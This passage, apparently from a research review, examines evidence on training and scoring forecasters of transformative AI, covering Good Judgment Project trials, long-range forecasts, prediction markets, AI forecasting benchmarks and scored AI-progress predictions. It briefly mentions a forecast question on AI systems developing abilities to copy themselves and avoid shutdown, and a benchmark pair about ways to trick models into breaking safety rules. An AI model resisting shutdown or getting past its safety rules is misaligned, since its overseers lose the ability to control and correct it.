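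|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Scenario training did about as well in the first year, with an 11% improvement. All of these differences were statistically significant, and training also made people less overconfident.

The rule about 30 questions applied after random assignment, so it may have biased the comparison. In year 1 the analysis covered 152 untrained people but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If the groups started at similar sizes, some of the gain may have come from weaker forecasters dropping out of the trained groups. This can't explain the whole effect, because in year 2 the groups were almost equal (194 and 205) and the gain was slightly larger. Some of the "untrained" people in year 2 had taken scenario training the year before,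 which would make the training look less useful than it was.

It is less clear which part of the training worked. In year 4, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, were more accurate than others, while the principles about political knowledge made no clear difference. But people may use comparison classes mainly when a question has a good one, so advice to use them may help less with transformative AI than with elections.

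The training also helped much less than waiting for news. In year 1, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last week. Probability training lowered the first-week score to 0.40. A forecast of transformative AI made decades ahead resembles a first-week forecast, because most of the relevant news is still to come.

### Practice, updating and selection

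Chang and colleagues also compared newcomers with people who had already spent a year in the tournament, and found no significant gain from this experience. In year 2, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In year 3, the veterans did slightly worse, with 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33.

The comparison is somewhat biased against finding a benefit from practice. Each year the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group, which took the best veterans out of the average. Some of the "newcomers" in year 3 came from rival research teams in the same tournament, so they had probably practised too. Even so, the veterans had forecast dozens of questions and seen their scores, so a large benefit should have been visible.

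Chang and colleagues did find a benefit from "targeted practice", which they measured as the number of forecasts a person made on each question. People who made more were generally more accurate. This is a strange measure of practice, since people can take in new information each time they return to a question. They may learn a lot about its subject, such as Syria, without learning much about forecasting. The project also let people choose how often to update, so more careful forecasters may have updated more often.

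None of these trials randomly assigned people to practise or not, so the evidence for practice is much weaker than the evidence for training, and weak results for practice don't prove that it is useless. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks 15 factors associated with accuracy by a mix of importance and confidence, with past performance in the same broad domain first and practice last.

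The project's most impressive result came from selection. After year 1, the researchers put the 60 best performers in five teams of 12. In year 2 these superforecasters averaged 0.25 on first-week forecasts, against 0.40 for trained people in ordinary teams. If their first-year scores had been due to luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. They did not, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that they did not the following year either.

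Part of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from working in elite teams. Ordinary teams were also more accurate than people working alone, and the project did not keep a random half of its best forecasters out of elite teams for comparison. The selection was also based on only one field, and superforecasters chosen for their record on geopolitics later underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

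### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The tournament questions resolved too soon to show how accuracy falls over decades. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, had collected some much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They note that Tetlock's earlier study, which Kahneman and Klein relied on, had no data on whether forecasts more than about five years ahead were futile.

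The forecasters gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

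The table uses the ordinary Brier score, from 0 to 1. The "base rate" columns show the score for assigning every country a probability equal to the frequency with which such changes actually occurred. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the base rate is a fairly demanding benchmark.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
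|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts score worse over longer periods partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes the base rate score worse too. The gap between forecasters and the base rate is therefore a better measure of skill than the score alone. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not.

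This is some of the best evidence that people can forecast decades ahead without having practised it. An expert can check only one or two 25-year forecasts in a career, so the nuclear experts could hardly have learned from checking earlier ones. They seem to have relied on knowing which governments wanted a bomb, which could build one and who might stop them. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

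But the result depends entirely on those three countries. The significance tests compared scores across 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, which included Pakistan and North Korea several times each. Anyone who understood those three countries would look skilled on the entire set. The border experts, who presumably also knew their subject well, did no better than the non-experts.

A single surprise could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. People who give a low probability of an AI catastrophe will likewise score better as long as none happens.

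The study also found a mistake that people could correct without waiting for outcomes. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance every five years therefore gives a 41% chance over 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually raised their later probabilities by less than this formula implies. The chance of transformative AI is unlikely to be the same in every period, but a forecaster can still work out the probability her forecasts imply for each period and ask whether she believes it.

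### A million resolved contracts

Prediction markets provide far more data than any tournament. In a typical market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. *The knowability of the future*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, analysed about a million resolved contracts on four platforms. The contracts covered 12 subject areas and ran for anything from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the prices implied, even for prices recorded long before the contracts resolved.

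Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026, in Hebrew) reports that the markets systematically gave probabilities that were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. So although markets are well calibrated on average, a forecaster cannot assume that the same is true of a market on AI. The technology result does not show that probabilities in AI markets are too high, because technology is a broad category.

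The study is good evidence that crowds can be well calibrated, but not that they discriminate well. It provides little evidence about practice, because traders who keep losing money tend to leave or bet less, so a market can improve even if no individual trader learns anything.

### Practising on puzzles

If the real question offers no feedback, a forecaster could practise on other problems that do. In "Feedbackloop-first Rationality" (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, proposed practising on difficult puzzles whose answers can be checked quickly, such as the problems in the book *Thinking Physics*. The learner works on a puzzle until she is confident, checks the answer, and then asks what would have led her to it sooner. Arnold hoped these habits would also help with confusing problems that have no answer to look up, including those in AI safety. He presented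 the method as an experiment and did not yet know whether it worked.

The proposal depends on transfer, in which practice on one task improves performance on another, and psychologists have mostly found less of it than they hoped. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that much of the improvement disappeared when the shapes or sizes changed. Around 1980 Ericsson and two colleagues trained a student to repeat back as many as 79 random digits, up from about seven. When they gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory. They found little or no benefit to general thinking skills when studies compared the training with another engaging activity.

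People can also fail to use an idea they already have. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most people did not think of it until the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

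None of this rules out Arnold's method. General rules seem to carry over better than skill at a particular task. The Good Judgment Project, for example, taught people a few principles at the start of the year, and they then did better on questions about subjects as varied as Syrian no-fly zones and Russian missile tests. A puzzle-solver who learns to write down her assumptions and look for the weakest one has learned a rule she could apply to AI.

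The puzzles are very different from forecasting transformative AI, though. A physics problem contains the information needed to solve it, and the relevant laws are known, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI doesn't know which facts matter or whether anybody has discovered them yet. Puzzle practice could even make her overconfident, if she gets used to problems where hard thinking leads to a definite answer. The transfer experiments suggest that she should practise on tasks as similar to AI forecasting as possible, and remind herself to use the same rules when forecasting AI.

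An experimenter could test Arnold's idea fairly easily by randomly assigning half of a group to a month of puzzles and the other half to reading about AI, then comparing their forecasts on one-year AI questions. The results would at least show whether the practice carries over to AI forecasts that people can score.

### AI systems as learners

AI forecasting systems could get much more practice than any person. Suppose that an event really has a 70% chance, and that one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is lower by 0.01, but on any one question the gap between their scores varies by about 0.09. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind before the difference was twice as large as its typical random error:

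(2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 336

A person who answers 100 questions a year would need more than three years. An AI system can answer that many in an afternoon if the questions have already resolved and it doesn't know the results. The second condition is hard to meet because developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include news of the outcomes. The safest tests use events that have not happened yet.

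In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result like the one observed 41% of the time. The benchmark includes questions that a computer generates from data such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

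However, the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later, and acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's trials had found that teams do better. AI systems may also rely on market prices they have seen. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

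Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections to the baseline are reasonable. FutureEval, a separate series of competitions run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. It compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A bot score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives their latest score as −0.26, far too close to zero to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

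Even without the 2024 baseline, these results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on short-range questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that they are now close, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

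It is unclear how much of this improvement came from practice at forecasting. Cassi's system searches for up-to-date information, breaks questions into parts and combines the answers of several models. De Neufville attributes much of the progress to models that reason better in general. If he is right, AI systems improved at forecasting partly because training on other tasks made them better at it, a kind of transfer that psychologists rarely find in people.

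More practice questions would not give AI systems feedback on the arrival of transformative AI either. Even on nearer-term AI progress, resolved questions teach less than their number suggests, because errors within a year tend to share causes. An AI system can work through a year's questions overnight, but it still has to wait for the next year's results.

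## Choosing tasks that would measure skill at judging AI futures

To train people to judge AI futures, or to find out who is already good at it, researchers first need a task on which more skilled people do better. Forecasting tournaments provide one for short-range questions about world events. Several research groups have built tasks closer to AI, but each leaves out something important.

### The expert-performance approach

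Psychologists used to pick experts by reputation or long experience, often more than ten years, and compare them with beginners. Since experience is a poor guide to skill, Ericsson and Jacqui Smith proposed in 1991 that researchers start from performance instead. Researchers first find tasks that capture what experts in the field are supposed to do well. They then reproduce these tasks under standard conditions, so that everyone faces the same problem, and study who does better and why. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) explain that researchers using this approach prefer objective scores on representative tasks to ratings, credentials or education.

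The classic example comes from the 1940s, before the theory existed. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, an internationally competitive chess player, gave players chess positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) trace the modern study of expertise to this work. Two players rarely face the same difficult position in real games, so their decisions are hard to compare. De Groot made the comparison easy by giving players the same positions, and stronger players chose better moves. They seemed to notice promising moves sooner than good but weaker players, though they did not look much further ahead.

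Chess skill is unusually easy to measure with one type of task, because playing well obviously depends on making good moves. In *Domain General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) note that in some other fields no single type of task may be enough. Judging AI futures is probably one of them, since it draws on knowledge of computing, economics and politics.

De Groot also knew from tournaments who the strong players were, so he could check that they did better on his positions. Nobody knows who is good at forecasting transformative AI. If well-known forecasters did badly on a new test, we could not tell whether the test failed to measure skill or the forecasters lacked it.

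### What a representative task would need

A good task for AI futures would have to meet at least four requirements:

- It has a checkable answer, preferably within a year or two.
- It is relevant to transformative AI, so that people who do better at it should also be better at judging when transformative AI will come or what it will do. For now, researchers can only argue for this link, because they can't test it.
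- It has enough independent items. On n yes-or-no items, a guesser's score typically varies by about 50/√n percentage points around 50%. That is 7.5 points with 45 items and 2.5 points with 400. To distinguish someone who is right 55% of the time from a guesser, a test needs about 400 items.
- A trend line doesn't do just as well. One way to check is to compare Brier scores:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / trend line's score)

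If the forecaster scores 0.15 and the trend line scores 0.16, her skill is about 0.06, so anyone could have matched most of her apparent accuracy by extending the trend line.

None of the obvious candidates meets all four.

| Candidate | Checkable answer | Relevance | Independent items | Resistance to a trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Yes, soon | Partial | Few, because surprises are shared | Low, except when the trend breaks |
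| Economic indicators | Yes, but slowly | High if the change is large | Few | Low while change is slow |
| Which research idea works | Yes, from experiments | Indirect | Hundreds or more | High |
| Which safety proposal is better | Only from other people's opinions | Indirect | Dozens | High |

Economic indicators can miss the change they are supposed to track, though they look attractive because transformative AI is partly an economic idea. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere gives the example of a restaurant owner who may never automate the existing jobs, and may instead open a different kind of restaurant with a menu that suits machines. A question about the share of old tasks that machines now do would be hard to settle. Even the price of computing power is unclear when an AI company raises a billion dollars from its suppliers and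 spends it on their chips and data centres.

### Predicting which research idea works

AI researchers often have to choose between ideas before they can test them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns this choice into a standard task. Each item describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, and the task is to predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. The answers come from published experiments. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the team's main model.

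They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Groups of five judged a total of 45 pairs in topics they knew, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Majority votes were right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Even the best researcher in each topic, picked after the results were in, was right on only 60%.

A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, or 29 to the researchers' 22. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The system's 77% on all 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence.

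Before the training, GPT-4.1 had scored only about 52%, so learning the outcomes of past comparisons added about 25 points. This gain suggests that the environment is valid in Kahneman and Klein's sense, since there were evidently cues to learn. The human experts had published an average of 19 papers each, but ordinary research doesn't require people to predict thousands of comparisons and check every answer. Nobody has given human researchers 6,000 pairs with the answers, so we don't know how much they would improve with the same practice.

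Wen and colleagues also trained the model to write out its reasoning before it answered, and it did no better than it had without training. They suspect the reasoning was poor to begin with, because the model had generated it while performing near chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success with explanations in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their small model reached 71% when it explained its answers and 77% when it gave only the answers. GPT-5, a far more capable model without this training, reached 61%.

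That second test is less like forecasting, because its main test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas. Its 869 test pairs are also not fully independent. They come from a pool of 693 ideas, and when one idea appears in several pairs, those answers can be right or wrong together.

The most realistic test used unpublished projects. Wen and colleagues took 33 comparisons from an earlier study in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A larger test would therefore be useful, but it would take researchers a lot of time.

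The task's weakness is that the skill may not carry over to questions about how companies and governments will respond to AI. The results could also help a forecaster by providing evidence about AI progress, since AI systems that pick good ideas may speed up AI research. She would then be using the test to learn about AI rather than to measure her own judgment.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this research ability more directly. On each of eight tasks, a model designs a series of experiments and learns from the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best attempt by human experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, although with so few tasks the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.15 and 4.4.

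The same experiments also show how much a trend can depend on the choice of measure. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final performance has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Extending these two trends gives very different forecasts for 2027.

### Judging safety proposals

Much of the research that matters for AI safety concerns future systems, so no experiment today can settle which project is best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses human opinion as the answer key instead. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of these proposals, and the model being tested gets a pair right if it picks the one the researcher preferred.

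At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. The figure rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. The 68% measures agreement with people outside the discussion, so it can't simply reflect one partner giving in to the other. The team then kept only comparisons where the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimated that experienced researchers would get 77% of these right.

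AI models did much worse. Baig and colleagues report scores from about 41% to 60%, with Fable 5 at the top. Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing, and the other models' scores were all consistent with chance. Part of the problem may be peculiar to this test. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the team hid the question.

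The human score of 77% shows that experienced researchers share some views about clear cases, but not that they are skilled at judging AI futures. The largest identified source of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. A test of forecasting skill would most need to score these judgments. The answer key contains only more opinions about them, so a model that scored 100% would have learned the researchers' mistakes along with their insights.

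Predictions are easier to check against something countable than against opinions, but the count may not measure the intended skill. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

### Near-term questions that would change minds

A near-term question is more relevant if its answer would change what people believe about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study it ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The 11 worried participants were all experts in the field, while 9 of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

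The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, rather than the arguments. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

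One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities seemed to matter little to either group's estimate. This is a problem for anyone who wants to practise on questions about those topics, which are among the easiest to score.

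Some arithmetic helps explain why a better question is hard to find. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose that a worried person gives an 80% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. She would move to 27% if they do and 17% if they don't, so her estimate today is

0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 17% = 25%

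A sceptic gives only a 20% chance that they will find them, and would move to 3% if they do and 0.5% if they don't:

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

The gap is 24 points today. It will stay the same if the evaluators find the abilities and shrink to 16.5 if they don't, so the question should bring the two closer on average. That is true only because the two expect different answers. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, any narrowing after one answer would be balanced by widening after the other, unless an answer reversed which of them had the higher estimate.

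Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also needed different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

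Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030, and one group may prove much more accurate. The institute leaves open how far people should then trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

### Why proven forecasters may not fit

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, but Sempere gives several reasons to be cautious about treating their record as grounds for siding with them. One is the lack of feedback. Another is that people who practise on short-range questions may pick up habits that are wrong for long-range ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is often good advice about the next six months but could be bad advice about the next thirty years. A forecaster may not know she has learned this rule, because it feels like good judgment.

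Forecasters can also get better records by ignoring rare events. Sempere imagines a world where a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic, has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is right, but one who says 0% will have a slightly better score until the catastrophe happens. There is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that it doesn't happen in 20 years, which would leave the worse forecaster with the better record. A representative task for AI futures would need to include enough sudden changes to expose forecasters who ignore them, and those are the hardest items to collect.

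The answer also depends on which good forecasters we ask. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members expect more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk. Both groups have strong records on shorter-term questions, so we can't use those records to decide which group to believe.

Long-range questions can also create bad incentives. If AI makes everybody immensely rich, a cash prize for having predicted it will be worth very little, so a forecaster who cares about the money should bet on the futures where she would need it. Careful updating also won't help her if she never considered the possibility that turns out to be true. Sempere thinks forecasters are likely to have this problem with AI, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of AI for years, failed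 to foresee the rise of large language models.

These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, and Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up forecasting. Forecasting does fairly well compared with books of theory or informal online debate, and scenario planning might rely even more on knowing in advance roughly how events will unfold.

### Measures that need no outcome

If outcomes are unavailable, researchers can still score forecasters against each other or against themselves. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which two groups of skilled forecasters, who don't communicate with each other, each predict the other group's median answer. Suppose the second group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 6%. Someone in the first group who predicted 5% has a squared error of 0.0001, and someone who predicted 20% has an error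 of 0.0196. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully and answer honestly can best predict its median by studying the evidence carefully herself.

The method gives people a reason to work hard on a question that may never resolve. But if the true chance is 20% and both groups have read the same misleading articles, a person who correctly answers 20% gets a worse score. People may also score well by knowing which views are fashionable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, although some may defer to their peers.

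The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index needs only one forecaster. David Weiss and James Shanteau built it on the idea that an expert should give different answers to different cases and similar answers to the same case:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here is the variance of a forecaster's average answers across cases, multiplied by the number of times she judged each case. Inconsistency is the average variance of her repeated answers to the same case. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2040 in three scenarios, then do so again a few months later, when they have forgotten their first answers.

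| Scenario | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI collapses | 10%, then 20% | 20%, then 40% |
| Investment grows steadily | 30%, then 40% | 30%, then 50% |
| AI takes over most AI research | 50%, then 60% | 40%, then 60% |

With answers measured in percentage points, A's index is 800 / 50 = 16 and B's is 200 / 200 = 1. B's answers vary about as much when the scenario stays the same as when it changes, so her numbers deserve little weight. A low index can therefore reveal poor judgment even when there is no outcome to check the answers against.

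A high index is much less informative, because somebody who applies a false theory very carefully will also score well. A's index would still be 16 if she halved all her probabilities, or if she subtracted each one from 100% and so judged that a collapse in investment made transformative AI more likely.

Agreement between people has the same limitation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, individual researchers agreed with the majority of their own group 75% of the time, but the majority was right less than half the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's toss counts toward the majority. The researchers also tended to share the mistake of preferring the more mathematically complex idea, often even when it worked less well. Asking more people with that preference would have increased agreement but not accuracy.

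## Forecasts of AI progress since 2020 and what forecasters learned

AI now advances so quickly that forecasters can often check a prediction within a year. The record since 2021 gives only weak support to the idea that practice with this feedback makes them more accurate. Most forecasters have expected too little progress on benchmarks, often even after hearing that earlier forecasts had been too low. A few have found and corrected specific mistakes, but the evidence for this comes mainly from their own accounts.

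### The first contests and surveys

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how well the best AI model would do a year later on two tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and AI experts were even further off.

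Surveys of AI researchers are harder to score because their main questions concern distant events. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2061 in a survey published in 2018, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the October 2023 survey. Almost all of the change came in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the researchers were responding to progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median was 24 years away, which fits that habit, but the median published in 2018 was more than 40 years away.

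The surveys can't show whether individual respondents learned anything. AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from about 700 to 2,778, so most of the respondents who produced the 2047 figure had not answered in 2022.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later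 achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad gold, the Brier scores are

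superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups' scores look similar, although the experts had thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the other group had.

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance a group gave to all of them would be the product of its four probabilities. The experts' product was about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the outcomes were in fact independent. But a single cause, such as models that reason better in general, could have produced all four surprises, so the evidence is much weaker.

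Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about 1.8 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend line. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold.

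The forecasters expected too much progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. A forecaster who learned from the AI questions that technology moves faster than people think would have done worse on these questions.

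The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Only 38 questions had resolved, and only some of those were about AI, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

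### One-year forecasts for 2025

The next large set of results was more encouraging. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked people to predict where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the outcomes. Revenue here is annualised (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve).

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
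|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
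| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so those respondents had much less change left to predict.

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents made a similar mistake when they predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average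 Brier score is

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to show much.

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

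These respondents were unusually sure that AI would soon be very capable, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as those who gave later dates, so long-run views were again a poor guide to short-run accuracy.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, should eventually provide better evidence because it questions the same people repeatedly. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it started with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

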